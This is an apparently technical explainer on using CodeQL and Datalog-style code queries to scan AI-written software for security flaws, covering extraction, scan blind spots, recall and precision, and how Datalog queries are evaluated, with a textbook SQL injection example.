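# Datalog-style code queries as a security check on AI-written software

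## What code queries are and why they are used on AI-written code

A code query is a question in a formal language about a program. A machine answers it by searching a database of facts about that program, such as that one function calls another, that a variable appears on line 40, or that an expression is the first argument of a particular call. Each kind of fact has its own table, or relation, and the tables that describe one program at one moment make up its code database. Programmers first used such queries to find their way around large programs. Security teams now use them to look for flaws, most often with CodeQL, a tool from the code-hosting company GitHub. When GitHub (2019) released CodeQL to researchers, the company described it as a way to "query code as though it were data".

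### A question that text search cannot answer

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to know which functions in the shop's software pass user input to its database of customers and orders. This matters because some programs paste a customer's search term straight into a database command. An attacker can then type part of a command instead of a search term, and the database will run it. This flaw is called SQL injection, after SQL, the standard language for database commands.

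A programmer might start with text search. If `execute` is the function that sends commands to the database, searching for it lists every line containing that word, including comments and many harmless calls whose commands never vary. Searching for the function that reads the web form gives another long list. Neither list shows which form inputs reach which database calls. Suppose `search_page`, in one file, reads the customer's words into a variable named `term` and passes them to `find_products`. In a second file, `find_products` receives the words as `text`, joins them to a command and calls `run`, which is in a third file and calls `execute`. No line contains both the form read and the database call, and the variable holding the customer's words has a different name in the second file.

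In a code database, the table of calls has one row for `search_page` calling `find_products` and another for `find_products` calling `run`. A query can combine these rows using the rule that if A calls B and B reaches C, then A reaches C. Datalog is a logic language for such rules, which derive new rows from stored ones until nothing new follows. A chain of calls doesn't show that user input reaches `run`, since `search_page` might call `find_products` with a fixed word. A security query therefore follows the value itself from function to function, a method known as taint tracking.

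Text search also does badly at finding missing code, because it only finds lines that contain a given word. *Program Queries*, a survey by Lo (2010), gives the example of Java classes that override the method `equals()` without overriding `hashCode()`. Java programs use `equals()` to decide whether two objects are equal and `hashCode()` to decide where to store them, so if a class overrides only one, a program can fail to find objects it has stored. In *QL for Source Code Analysis*, de Moor, Verbaere and colleagues ran a short query for nearly the same problem on about 570,000 lines of Java, and it returned 28 classes.

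### Terms for what a scan reports

Code queries are a form of static analysis, which examines code without running it. Testing, by contrast, involves running the program on chosen inputs and observing what happens. Vendors sell static analysis for security as static application security testing (SAST). GitHub (2020) used that term for its code scanning product, which runs CodeQL on every change to a program.

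A CWE is a numbered type of weakness, such as SQL injection, which is CWE-89 in any program. A CVE is one published vulnerability in one product, such as CVE-2018-11776 in Apache Struts, a framework for Java web applications. A query usually targets a CWE and may lead to several CVEs. The CVE list doesn't include every known flaw. In 2019, GitHub said that forty percent of new open source vulnerabilities had no CVE number when they were announced.

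An alert is one reported match of a query in a program. It may point to a real flaw or to harmless code that happens to fit the pattern. Two measures describe how good a set of alerts is. Recall is the share of real flaws that the scan reports, and precision is the share of reports that are real flaws. Take a program of ten files, four of which contain one SQL injection flaw each, and a scan that raises five alerts, each in a different file:

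| Files | Real flaw? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no |
| 5, 6 | no | yes |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | no | no |

The scan found three of the four flaws, so its recall is 75%. Three of its five alerts were right, so its precision is 60%. Either figure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A query that flagged all ten files would have 100% recall but only 40% precision, while one that flagged only file 1 would have 100% precision but only 25% recall.

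Anyone can work out the precision by checking the five alerts. Working out the recall also requires knowing about file 4, the one flawed file among the five that produced no alert. Nobody has a full list of flaws for a new program before release, so researchers measure recall by scanning programs whose flaws they already know.

### From Linton's Omega to CodeQL

Lo traces program queries to systems for FORTRAN code in the 1970s. Omega, which Mark Linton described in a 1984 paper on relational views of programs, was one of the earliest systems to store a detailed picture of a program in a relational database. *CodeQuest* (Hajiyev, Verbaere and de Moor, 2006) reports that Omega kept 58 relations in a commercial-style database system named INGRES, and that its users wrote queries in that system's own language. Omega was very slow. Lo reports that a query that displayed 1,000 lines of code took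 446 seconds. It also did not allow recursion, the repeated application of a rule to its own results, so a user could not ask about a chain of calls without fixing its length in advance. Later researchers turned to Prolog, a logic language that has recursion, but Prolog queries could run forever on circular chains, and the systems held all their facts in main memory.

CodeQuest, which Hajiyev and colleagues built at Oxford, addressed both speed and recursion. Users wrote queries in Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog whose queries always finish. The tool translated these into SQL for an ordinary database system to run, so it benefited from decades of work on making database queries fast. On one query, which looked for methods that a program's main method never reaches, switching off the database's optimiser raised the running time from 3.8 seconds to 404 seconds. The leading rival tool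 for Java could not load the largest program in the tests, Eclipse, a programming environment with 1.6 million lines of code. CodeQuest could, but took about 45 minutes on the faster of two database systems, compared with 9 minutes to compile Eclipse.

Queries were still laborious to write. In SQL, code queries "can take many pages", according to de Moor (2007) in *Object Oriented Queries Over Software Systems*. Plain Datalog was compact but gave query writers no good way to build on one another's work, and de Moor and colleagues called it "too Spartan". In 2007 they responded with .QL, a language that looks somewhat like SQL, takes its meaning from Datalog and adds classes, so that an expert can define a notion such as "database call" once in a library and everyone else can use it by name. The first .QL system did not store control flow, the order in which a program's statements can run,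 so it could not yet support the deeper analyses that other researchers were writing in Datalog.

By 2016 the language had become QL, and Avgustinov, de Moor and colleagues (2016) reported in *QL* on security analyses for Java and C++ that tracked untrusted data from one function to the next and caught SQL injection. They had also replaced the translation into SQL with their own engine, because most SQL systems handled the deeply recursive results badly. To test how concise QL was, they rewrote the 101 checks of Error Prone, a bug finder for Java. The original Java code was 3.5 times as long as the QL version. But on a program of about 1.5 million lines, 97 of the checks took 201 seconds in QL and 46 in the original, mainly because Error Prone looks at one file at a time and a QL query runs over the whole program. The extra time is often worthwhile for security, because a flaw can span several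 files, as the shop's did with three.

In 2006, de Moor and colleagues drew on the Oxford research to found Semmle, the company behind .QL and QL. GitHub (2019) announced its purchase of Semmle in September of that year and released CodeQL two months later, free for use on open source code. .QL is the 2007 language, and QL is its later form. CodeQL is the whole analysis tool, and its documentation describes QL as the language that underlies it (GitHub, *About the QL language*).

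### More code than people can read

Coding agents are AI systems that plan a change to a program, edit the files and run the tests with little human help. They can write code much faster than a colleague can review it. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by the company ArmorCode, in which 40% picked the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. In a separate survey by the company Flux, nearly half of the respondents' organisations were already running AI-generated code in production. ArmorCode sells security software, so it has an interest in reporting such concerns, and its survey measured leaders' opinions rather than the amount of unreviewed code. Still, the two results make it plausible that organisations are using AI-generated code while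 many of the people responsible for its security doubt that reviewers can keep up.

Expert reviewers were scarce before coding agents arrived. In 2019 GitHub estimated that developers outnumbered security professionals 500 to one. If each developer now submits several times as much code, experts can review an even smaller share of it, and hiring is unlikely to make up the difference.

An automatic check looks attractive here because an expert writes a query once and a machine can then run it on every change, using only some computing time. Avgustinov and colleagues measured 201 seconds on a laptop for 1.5 million lines of code, more than a person could read in an afternoon, though that time excludes building the code database. The same query on the same database gives the same answer every time, and each alert points to a particular place in the code. A query matches code in the same way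 whether a person or a model wrote it. GitHub has built the check into its own coding agent, which has used CodeQL since October 2025 to scan the code it generates.

### Finding known patterns and showing that code is safe

Anyone who has to approve AI-written code for release should consider separately whether queries find known patterns of flaw across large amounts of code and whether a clean scan, one with no alerts, shows that a particular piece of AI-written code is safe. Success at finding known patterns does not imply that code with a clean scan is safe.

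Code queries have a good record of finding known patterns of flaws. *Improving Software Security via Variant Analysis*, a University of Oxford case study of the impact of its own research, credits Semmle's security team with more than 100 CVEs by September 2019, in prominent software such as the Linux kernel and the VLC media player. By January 2020, Semmle's free service was analysing every change to more than 135,000 projects. A university will not dwell on failures when it describes its own successes, but CVEs are public records that others can inspect. These results show that the queries can catch serious flaws in heavily used code, but they don't provide a recall figure, because nobody knows how many flaws the queries missed in the same projects. The same limit applies to GitHub's claim, reported by Pogorelec, that it detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities from January through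 October 2026.

A clean scan means that no query in the set matched anything in the code database. A flawed program can still get a clean scan if no query exists for its flaw. Someone usually has to recognise a mistake before anyone can write a query for it. The code database may also lack the facts a query needs. The 2007 system, for example, lacked control flow information, so no query could establish whether a safety check ran before or after the dangerous call. Some tools also don't support the program's language. CodeQL does not cover PHP, a common language for websites, so an online shop written in PHP would get no CodeQL alerts for its search page, however badly the page was written.

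Some flaws have no suspicious pattern to match. Suppose a coding agent adds a page that displays an invoice. The page sends the invoice number to the database safely but never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it, so any customer can read everyone else's invoices. The mistake is in the rule about who may see what, and if the shop's owner never wrote that rule into the program, the code database has no row for it. GitHub calls such errors flaws in business logic and looks for them with an AI-based scan that runs alongside CodeQL.

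## Building a database from the program

Before any query can run, an extractor has to turn the program's source code into a database. If a file is missing from that database, the scan reports no alerts for it, just as it would for a file without flaws.

### From source text to tables

Each language needs its own extractor. Avgustinov and colleagues built theirs on the front ends of existing compilers, which read source code and check its grammar before translation begins. CodeQL still has one extractor per language, and a project that mixes Python and C++ gets two databases.

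An extractor first parses a file, splitting the text into its grammatical parts and arranging them as a syntax tree. The tree for the JavaScript comparison `x === 1` has the comparison at the top and `x` and `1` as its two children. The extractor then resolves names, which means working out which uses of a name refer to the same variable. Twenty functions in a program may each have a variable called `term`, and a query that follows a value has to distinguish them. For compiled languages such as Java, the extractor also records types, as GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes. An expression's type, such as a number, a piece of text or a database connection, helps determine which function a call will run when several share a name. Python programmers often don't declare types, so Avgustinov and colleagues added an analysis, written in QL, that works out from the whole program which objects a Python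 expression could refer to.

The extractor writes its results as rows in a text file, which GitHub's *CodeQL glossary* calls a TRAP file. CodeQL loads the rows into tables according to a schema, a file that lists every table and its columns. The finished database is a folder that also holds a copy of the source files, so that an alert can display the line it refers to. For a Python project, one command does all of this:

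```
codeql database create shop-db --language=python
```

### An example handler and its rows

Suppose a coding agent has written a new search page for the online shop. It uses Flask, a Python library for web programs, and `sqlite3`, Python's library for a small database system called SQLite:

```python
 1  import sqlite3
 2  from flask import Flask, request
 3
 4  app = Flask(__name__)
 5
 6  @app.route("/search")
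 7  def search():
 8      term = request.args["q"]
 9      sql = "SELECT name FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
10      db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
11      rows = db.execute(sql)
12      return rows.fetchall()
```

The function `search` is a handler, meaning the web program runs it whenever a browser requests a particular address, here `/search`. Line 8 reads the customer's search term from the request, line 9 joins it into an SQL command, and line 11 sends the command to the database. This allows the simplest form of SQL injection. A customer who searches for `' UNION SELECT email FROM customers --` closes the quotation mark early and adds a second `SELECT` to the command. If the database has a `customers` table with an `email` column, the page returns the customers' email addresses.

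Avgustinov and colleagues describe a relation named `exprs` that stores the syntax tree of a JavaScript program. Each row lists a child expression, its kind, its parent and its index, which is its position among the parent's children, counting from 0. In their example, the comparison `x === 1` is numbered 0, `x` is numbered 1 and the literal `1` is numbered 2. Kinds are also numbered, with 1 for a variable and 0 for a whole number. So the row `exprs(1, 1, 0, 0)` means that expression 1 is a variable and the first child of expression 0. The row for the literal is `exprs(2, 0, 0, 1)`.

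The same scheme works for the Python handler. The table below covers the right-hand sides of lines 8, 9 and 11. It gives the kinds as words, following the names in GitHub's *Class Expr*, whereas a database would store them as number codes. The name to the left of each `=` sign has index 0 in its statement, so the right-hand side has index 1.

| Child | Kind | Parent | Index | Source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
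| 1 | Subscript | line 8 | 1 | `request.args["q"]` |
| 2 | Attribute | 1 | 0 | `request.args` |
| 3 | Name | 2 | 0 | `request` |
| 4 | Str | 1 | 1 | `"q"` |
| 5 | BinaryExpr | line 9 | 1 | `"SELECT … '" + term + "'"` |
| 6 | BinaryExpr | 5 | 0 | `"SELECT … '" + term` |
| 7 | Str | 6 | 0 | `"SELECT … '"` |
| 8 | Name | 6 | 1 | `term` |
| 9 | Str | 5 | 1 | `"'"` |
| 10 | Call | line 11 | 1 | `db.execute(sql)` |
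| 11 | Attribute | 10 | 0 | `db.execute` |
| 12 | Name | 11 | 0 | `db` |
| 13 | Name | 10 | 1 | `sql` |

Python adds from left to right, so line 9 contains two additions, one inside the other. A rule establishes that `term` is part of the whole command by following the parent column from expression 8 to 6 and then to 5.

The last column is included only to help the reader. The `exprs` relation doesn't store names or text, so a second table records that expression 8 is called `term`, and a third records that expression 4 has the value `q`. CodeQL's real tables are similar. GitHub's schema for Go programs declares an `exprs` table with these four columns and a separate table for the values of literals.

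### What the tree leaves out

A syntax tree describes how pieces of code fit together, but not the order in which they run. CodeQL represents that order with a control flow graph, which links each step to the steps that can come next. In the handler, line 8 leads to line 9 and so on down to line 12. If the agent had put a check of the search term between lines 8 and 9, the check would have two successors, one for terms that pass and one for terms that fail. Avgustinov and colleagues explain that a QL class can treat the expressions already in the database as steps and give each one its successors, so such a graph doesn't need an extra copy of the program.

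Calls take more work because the rows for line 11 don't identify the function behind `db.execute`. But `db` got its value on line 10 from `sqlite3.connect`, and `sqlite3` came from the import on line 1, so `db` is a connection to an SQLite database and `execute` is its function for running commands. When a call leads to another function in the same program, CodeQL can continue into that function's rows. It can't do that here because the code of `sqlite3` isn't part of the shop's project. For popular libraries, CodeQL relies on library models, which are written summaries of how a library call passes data on. GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks* lists Flask and `sqlite3` among the Python libraries that CodeQL covers.

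The data flow graph links each place where a value appears to the places it can go next. Expression 1 supplies the value of `term`, which expression 8 reads on the following line. Expression 5 supplies the value of `sql`, which expression 13 passes to `execute`. The value changes between expressions 8 and 5, because joining the search term to other text produces a new text. A security query needs an extra rule there that treats the new text as untrusted because part of it is untrusted.

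### Extraction with and without a build

The Python extractor reads source files directly. Programs in C++, Java or Swift normally go through a build, in which scripts fetch libraries, generate more source files and run a compiler. CodeQL can monitor that build. Each time the build starts the compiler on a file, CodeQL copies the file and collects facts about it. The extractor therefore works with the same settings, library versions and generated files as the real program.

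When CodeQL creates a database by monitoring a build, it leaves out any code that the build doesn't compile. Build tools save time by skipping files that haven't changed, so GitHub's *Preparing your code for CodeQL analysis* recommends a full rebuild for C# projects. Gradle, a build tool for Java, can use a background process that is already running, where CodeQL can't detect the build. The automatic build for Swift compiles only the largest product that a project defines. Monitoring can also change the build. CodeQL adds settings to the C# compiler to make sure that every component ends up in the database, and GitHub's *CodeQL build options and steps for compiled languages* warns that the code may build differently as a result.

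For C, C++, C#, Java and Rust, CodeQL can instead create the database without a build. GitHub makes this the default for those languages, so many teams scan this way without having chosen to. It's useful for someone who has just received a large amount of unfamiliar AI-written code and doesn't yet know how to build it. But the extractor has to guess at things that a build would have settled:

- In C and C++, it infers the compiler settings and the locations of shared files. The results can suffer if the code depends heavily on macros, abbreviations that the compiler expands, whose definitions are missing from those files.
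- In Java and C#, it uses one version of each library, usually the newest, even if different parts of the program need different versions.
- If two Java or C# classes have the same name, it may fail to find the target of a call. Any path of untrusted data through that call then breaks off.
- Code that the build would have generated is largely absent. The C# extractor does recreate some of it, such as web page templates.

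CodeQL always needs a build to analyze Kotlin, which many projects mix with Java. If someone scans a mixed project without a build, CodeQL skips the Kotlin files and issues a warning.

How much this matters is debatable. GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages* rates the accuracy of a scan without a build as good, the same as for a build that CodeQL works out automatically, and reserves "best" for builds whose steps the user has written. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Build Mode None Used* tells the department's software teams to avoid the no-build mode for compiled languages. For code about to go into production, the department's rule seems better, though a scan without a build is still far better than no scan. GitHub itself suggests user-written build steps for high-risk projects once a team has dealt with its first alerts.

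### How extraction fails without stopping the scan

An extractor failure that lets the scan finish with few or no alerts is more dangerous than a crash, which someone usually notices.

The simplest case is a language that CodeQL doesn't support. GitHub's *Code scanning with CodeQL* currently lists C and C++, C#, Go, Java and Kotlin, JavaScript and TypeScript, Python, Ruby, Rust, Swift, and the workflow files of GitHub Actions, a service that runs builds and tests automatically. GitHub warns that scanning any other language may produce no alerts. CodeQL doesn't support PHP, shell scripts, or the Terraform files and Dockerfiles that set up servers, and GitHub now passes all of these to an AI-based scan, according to its *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). Support can also end. Semmle had analyses for Scala, Cobol and PL/SQL in 2016, but none is on GitHub's list today. The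 list of supported versions stops at Python 3.13 and TypeScript 5.9, so a file that uses newer syntax may not parse.

A lot of AI-written code is in languages that CodeQL does not support. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub projects for files with comments crediting an AI tool. Of the 17,062 files left after they removed duplicates and text files, 6,634 (39%) were in languages CodeQL did not support. They searched in February 2024, before CodeQL covered Rust, so the share may be a little lower now.

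CodeQL can fail on files even in a language it supports. It reported errors in 41 of the 69 TypeScript files that credited GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but in only 3 of the 1,485 that credited ChatGPT. Schreiber and Tippe describe the problems as syntax errors and consider them negligible because they affected only 116 of 7,696 files overall. That is fair for the collection as a whole but not for Copilot's TypeScript, where most files had errors. The paper's figure of 7.14% flawed files for that group works out as 2 of the 28 files without errors. The files in the study are almost three years old, so they don't show that today's models often write code that doesn't parse.

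Problems caused by missing libraries are harder to notice. In languages such as Java and C#, CodeQL tries to download the libraries a project uses, and it loses accuracy if it can't. As a result, two databases made from identical source code on different days may differ. GitHub recommends keeping local copies of the libraries, partly to reduce the risk of losing alerts when an outside download service isn't working well.

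A mistake in the command can produce an empty database. Someone used to scanning C++ might add a build command when scanning a Python project, and that command then replaces the normal extraction.

### Snippets without their project

Another problem, especially with AI-written code, is that people often scan it in pieces. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave ten models 84 prompts for C and C++ code, once with a general instruction and once with an instruction to write secure code. They then scanned each set of 84 answers as one codebase. Schreiber and Tippe took single files from many unrelated projects and sorted them into eleven databases, one for each combination of AI tool and language. They scanned only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, partly because fragments in compiled languages might not compile. Both designs are reasonable for comparing AI tools, but neither can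 find a flaw that depends on the rest of a project.

A developer who pastes an assistant's answer into an empty folder and scans it has the same problem. Suppose the answer contains only lines 7 to 12 of the search page, because the project already has the imports. The text parses, and CodeQL counts the file as a success. But without line 2, nothing connects `request` to Flask, so a query that looks for data arriving through Flask has no starting point. It reports nothing, even though lines 8 to 11 contain the whole flaw. In the shop's earlier search code, which was spread over three files, scanning only the middle function, `find_products`, would also miss the flaw. That function joins the text into a command but contains neither the form input nor the call to the database. In both cases, the developer can fix the problem by putting the new code in its place in the project and extracting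 the whole project.

### Checks to make before trusting a result

A reviewer should first compare the files CodeQL extracted with the files present. GitHub has a status page that gives the percentage of files scanned in each language, along with a downloadable list of every file and whether its extraction succeeded. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Source code not scanned* tells its teams to investigate whenever fewer files were scanned than are present.

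Some code can go unscanned even when the figure is 100%. GitHub's *About the tool status page* explains that a file counts as scanned if CodeQL processed some of its lines, and that the percentage ignores any files that the project's settings exclude. The status page also covers only the default branch, which is usually the version that the team has already accepted. A coding agent's new work normally arrives on a separate branch, so the reviewer needs the log of the scan that ran on that branch.

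The log counts the files that CodeQL extracted successfully, those with errors and those with warnings. But *Viewing code scanning logs*, a page of GitHub's documentation, notes that these counts include only files that CodeQL came across during the analysis. If a project has 120 Python files and the log shows 110 successes and 2 errors, the other 8 files never reached the extractor, so they caused no error. Only a separate count of the project's files will reveal them. The 2 errors are also worth checking, particularly if they are in files that the agent has just written.

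The reviewer should then list the languages in the project and compare them with the languages in the scan. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Scannable languages not scanned* describes this check for languages that CodeQL supports but nobody has switched on. The list should also include unsupported languages, because someone has to examine that code another way.

For a small change, the reviewer has a quicker test. The database folder contains a copy of the source files used to build the database, so the reviewer can look there for each file the agent added or edited. If a file is missing, no query has examined it.

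## Writing a query and how it is evaluated

Once a program's files are in a code database, queries can combine the database's rows. People write CodeQL queries in QL, and CodeQL translates them into a form of Datalog before running them, as GitHub's *Evaluation of QL programs* explains. Datalog has few parts, and they determine most of what a query can and can't do.

### Facts, rules and rounds

A Datalog fact is a row in a table. Suppose a program has five functions, numbered 1 to 5, and each one except the last calls the next. The relation `edge` then has four rows:

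```
edge(1, 2).   edge(2, 3).   edge(3, 4).   edge(4, 5).
```

A reviewer may want to know which functions can set off which others, either directly or through a chain of calls. Two rules put the answer in a new relation, `path`:

```
path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
path(X, Z) :- path(X, Y), edge(Y, Z).
```

Here `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". X, Y and Z are variables that can stand for any function. The upper rule makes every edge a path. The lower rule extends a path by one edge, so if there is a path from X to Y and an edge from Y to Z, there is a path from X to Z. This rule is recursive because it uses `path` to define `path`.

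A Datalog engine, the program that runs the rules, starts with an empty `path` and applies both rules in rounds:

| Round | New pairs | Number of new pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1→4, 2→5 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 1→5 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 10 |

Round 5 adds no new pairs, so the engine stops. The ten pairs are the least fixpoint of the rules, which means that applying the rules again changes nothing and no smaller set of pairs satisfies them. A larger set could also satisfy them. Adding paths from function 5 to all five functions would break neither rule, but the four facts don't support those paths.

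Krötzsch (2025), in *Modern Datalog*, shows that the least fixpoint contains exactly the rows that have a proof, meaning a series of rule applications that starts from stored facts. The proof of 1→5 uses all four edges. The order in which the engine applies the rules doesn't affect the result. An alert is also a derived row, so it always has a proof, but the proof is only as reliable as the facts and rules it uses.

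### Joining only the newest rows

The simplest method is to apply both rules in each round to everything found so far, but this repeats a lot of work. In round 3, the engine would derive the seven earlier pairs again to find two new ones. Over the five rounds it would derive 40 pairs, only 10 of them distinct.

Semi-naive evaluation avoids the repetition by extending only the newest rows. In round 3, the engine looks for edges that extend the three pairs from round 2. It extends 1→3 to 1→4 and 2→4 to 2→5, but finds no edge that extends 3→5. It can ignore the older pairs because it has already tried to extend them. This way, the engine derives each of the ten pairs once.

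This works so neatly because the lower rule uses `path` only once in its conditions, a form called linear recursion. Hajiyev and colleagues found that most recursive code queries have this form. The alternative is to join two paths:

```
path(X, Z) :- path(X, Y), path(Y, Z).
```

A lecture from Duke University compares the two forms on a chain of five. Joining paths to paths takes three steps instead of four, but it can require more work. The engine must combine the newest rows with all existing ones, and it may derive the same pair in several ways. For example, it can build 1→4 from 1→2 and 2→4, or from 1→3 and 3→4.

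Fewer derivations don't always save time. When Hajiyev and colleagues ran CodeQuest on Microsoft's SQL Server, semi-naive evaluation was faster for most queries. On IBM's DB2 it was usually slower, because each round created and deleted temporary tables, which DB2 did slowly.

An engine can save more work by computing only the part of a relation that a query needs. If the reviewer asks only what function 3 can reach, the engine can start from 3 and derive two pairs instead of ten. Hajiyev and colleagues built a simple version of this into CodeQuest. They then searched the abc compiler and Polyglot, the framework it's built on, for methods that the main method never reaches. With this optimisation, CodeQuest took 13 seconds on DB2. Without it, neither CodeQuest nor any rival system tested could complete the search.

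### Why plain Datalog always finishes

Evaluation of a plain Datalog query always stops because the rules can't create new values. Every variable in a rule's conclusion must also appear in its conditions, so each derived row contains only values already in the database or the rules. For example, five functions form only 25 ordered pairs, so a relation containing such pairs can have at most 25 rows. Each round of evaluation either adds at least one row or is the last.

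This also holds for circular chains. If function 5 called function 1, the engine would find five new pairs in each of the first five rounds, reach all 25, and stop after a sixth round that added nothing. It stops because a relation is a set, so a repeated row doesn't count as new. The recursion built into many SQL systems keeps duplicates, so a query over a circular chain could run forever, deriving 1→2 again and again. For that reason, Hajiyev and colleagues couldn't use it for queries over the call graph. *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries* (2025) treats the use of sets as one of six properties that determine how a recursive query behaves, and describes a tool that checks such properties before a program runs.

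A badly written query can take far too long, even though it is guaranteed to finish. For example, a relation with two columns over a million expressions could have a trillion rows. Krötzsch shows that, for a fixed set of rules, the number of derived rows grows at most polynomially with the size of the database, so it can't grow exponentially.

QL weakens the guarantee because it includes arithmetic and text operations, which can produce values that aren't in the database. This predicate, QL's term for a named relation that a query defines, counts from 0 to 100:

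```ql
int counter() {
  result = 0
  or
  result = counter() + 1 and result <= 100
}
```

Without the limit of 100, every round would add another number. GitHub's *QL language specification* defines ordinary integers as 32-bit, so the count would run out of new values only after more than two billion rounds. Strings have no such limit, so a predicate that kept adding a letter to its own results could continue until the computer ran out of memory.

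CodeQL's compiler rejects queries in which a variable isn't restricted to a finite set of values, such as `from int i select i`, which requests every integer. But this check doesn't stop a recursive predicate that counts upward without limit, because each number is computed from one the engine already has. Schäfer, Avgustinov and de Moor acknowledge in *Algebraic Data Types for Object-oriented Datalog* (2017) that combining arithmetic with recursion makes it possible to write predicates that never finish.

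QL also gained a way to create structured values, such as pairs and lists, while a query runs. One reason was that the control flow graph had been awkward to represent. In 2016 QL used expressions as the graph's steps, but some parts of the syntax tree aren't steps, and no expression naturally represents a function's entry or exit. Plain Datalog can express only computations whose running time is polynomial in the size of the data. With structured values it can express any computation, including ones that run forever, so the query's writer has to add limits to make sure it finishes.

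### Why a relation can't depend on its own absence

Security queries often look for something that is missing, such as a check before a database call, so they need a way to express "not". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Datalog with Negation* illustrates this with pairs that have no path between them. If `node` lists the five functions, the rule is:

```
unreachable(X, Y) :- node(X), node(Y), not path(X, Y).
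```

Of the 25 possible pairs, 10 are in `path`, so `unreachable` should contain the other 15. The engine must finish `path` before it applies the new rule. If it applied the rule after round 1, when it hasn't yet found 1→5, it would wrongly list function 5 as unreachable from function 1. Datalog engines therefore sort relations into layers and complete each layer before any rule can use "not" on it, a method called stratification.

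No such order exists if a relation depends on its own absence. Krötzsch gives the example of two rules, one making every human who isn't an adult underage and the other making every human who isn't underage an adult. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is human. If an engine applies the rules one at a time, it classifies Alice as underage or adult depending on which rule it applies first. If it applies both at once, it puts Alice in both groups, then in neither, and keeps alternating forever. Most Datalog systems reject such rules.

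QL is slightly more permissive and allows recursion through an even number of negations. In GitHub's example, a person's family line is extinct if the person is dead and has no descendant whose own line is not extinct. The two negations cancel out, so the rule is the same as requiring every descendant's line to be extinct. As the engine finds more extinct lines, it never has to withdraw an earlier result.

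When the extractor misses a file, the missing facts can only remove results from a query without "not", but they can also add false results to a query that uses it. Hajiyev and colleagues had this problem when they searched for methods that abc's main method never reaches. To compare CodeQuest with tools that couldn't handle the full program, they left out Polyglot's code, and they warned that the results would be "highly inaccurate". A method that abc reached only through Polyglot would have looked unused. Similarly, a query for unchecked database calls may report a safe call if the safety check is in a file that the extractor missed.

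### What QL adds to Datalog

A query writer could use plain Datalog for everything, but would have to remember what each column of each table means and change every query whenever a table's layout changed. QL hides the tables behind classes. In most programming languages, a class is a template for creating objects. In QL it is a logical property, and its members are all the values that have the property. In the 2016 numbering that Avgustinov and colleagues use, kind 2 in the `exprs` relation is an equality comparison, so a class of comparisons needs only one condition:

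```ql
class Comparison extends Expr {
  Comparison() { exprs(this, 2, _, _) }
}
```

The underscores match any value, so an expression belongs to `Comparison` if it has a row in `exprs` with kind 2. `extends Expr` means that every `Comparison` is also an `Expr`. Classes can overlap, because one value can have several properties. For example, Avgustinov and colleagues define classes of even digits and prime digits, and 2 belongs to both.

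Types also work differently in QL. Java reports an error when a programmer passes an arbitrary whole number to a function that expects a digit, whereas QL treats the type as an extra condition and ignores values that don't meet it. If a predicate accepts digits below five and a query applies it to all integers, the result is 0 to 4. This makes queries shorter, because a type can act as a filter, but it can also hide mistakes. If someone searching the shop's code declares the argument of `execute` as `Str`, the class for literal text, the query will skip `db.execute(sql)` without an error message, because `sql` is a name. The compiler warns about some conditions that can never match anything, but as Avgustinov and colleagues point out, no compiler can find them all. A new security query should therefore first run on code known to contain the flaw.

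A class can have its own predicates, and a more specific class can redefine them. Avgustinov and colleagues give the class of digits a predicate `kind` whose result is "digit". The class of even digits redefines `kind` to give "even", and the class of even primes redefines it to give "even prime". For each value, QL uses the definition from the most specific class that contains it, so `kind` gives "even" for 4 and "even prime" for 2. If two classes contain a value and neither is more specific than the other, QL returns the results of both definitions.

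Avgustinov and colleagues admit that using several definitions together can confuse beginners, but it's useful for following data through a program. One definition might cover data moving within a function and another data passed in from a caller. If a function receives a value and later assigns a new one to the same variable, the analysis needs both definitions.

When CodeQL translates a query into Datalog, each class becomes a relation with one column, and each of its predicates becomes a relation with an extra column for the value it describes. The translation uses "not" to pick the most specific definition, so the general definition of `kind` applies only to digits that aren't in the class of even digits. The translation produces many unnecessary rules, which an optimiser simplifies. In a small example with just the digit and even-digit classes, the optimiser reduces eleven rules to two.

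### A query for useless expressions

Avgustinov and colleagues open their paper with a query to find JavaScript code that computes a value and then discards it. The usual cause is a typing error. In JavaScript, `isAdmin = false;` assigns `false` to the variable, while `isAdmin == false;` only compares the two and discards the result. If a coding agent wrote the comparison instead of the assignment in code meant to remove a user's administrator rights, the user would keep them.

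An expression's value can also be lost inside a sequence. JavaScript allows several expressions in one statement, separated by commas. It evaluates them all but keeps only the value of the last. In the following version of the query, one predicate has a new name and some conditions are in a different order:

```ql
import javascript

predicate valueDiscarded(Expr e) {
  exists(ExprStmt s | s.getExpr() = e)
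  or
  exists(SeqExpr seq, int i | e = seq.getOperand(i) |
    i < count(seq.getOperand(_)) - 1 or valueDiscarded(seq)
  )
}

from Expr e
where valueDiscarded(e) and e.isPure() and not e instanceof VoidExpr
select e, "Nothing uses this value."
```

The `import` line loads a library of classes for JavaScript. The predicate then lists the ways a program can discard an expression's value. The expression may be a whole statement, it may come before the last expression in a sequence, or it may be last in a sequence whose own value the program discards. That last case makes the predicate recursive.

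The final three lines are the query itself. `from` names the variable, `where` sets the conditions, and `select` determines what to report. QL puts `from` first, where SQL puts `select`, so that an editor can use each variable's type to suggest how to complete the next line. An expression is pure if evaluating it changes nothing else in the program. The query leaves out expressions that begin with `void`, because programmers use that word to discard a value on purpose.

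The condition `e = seq.getOperand(i)` looks like a function call that takes a sequence and a position and returns an expression. CodeQL translates it into a statement about the `exprs` relation:

$$\exists k.\ \mathit{exprs}(e, k, \mathit{seq}, i)$$

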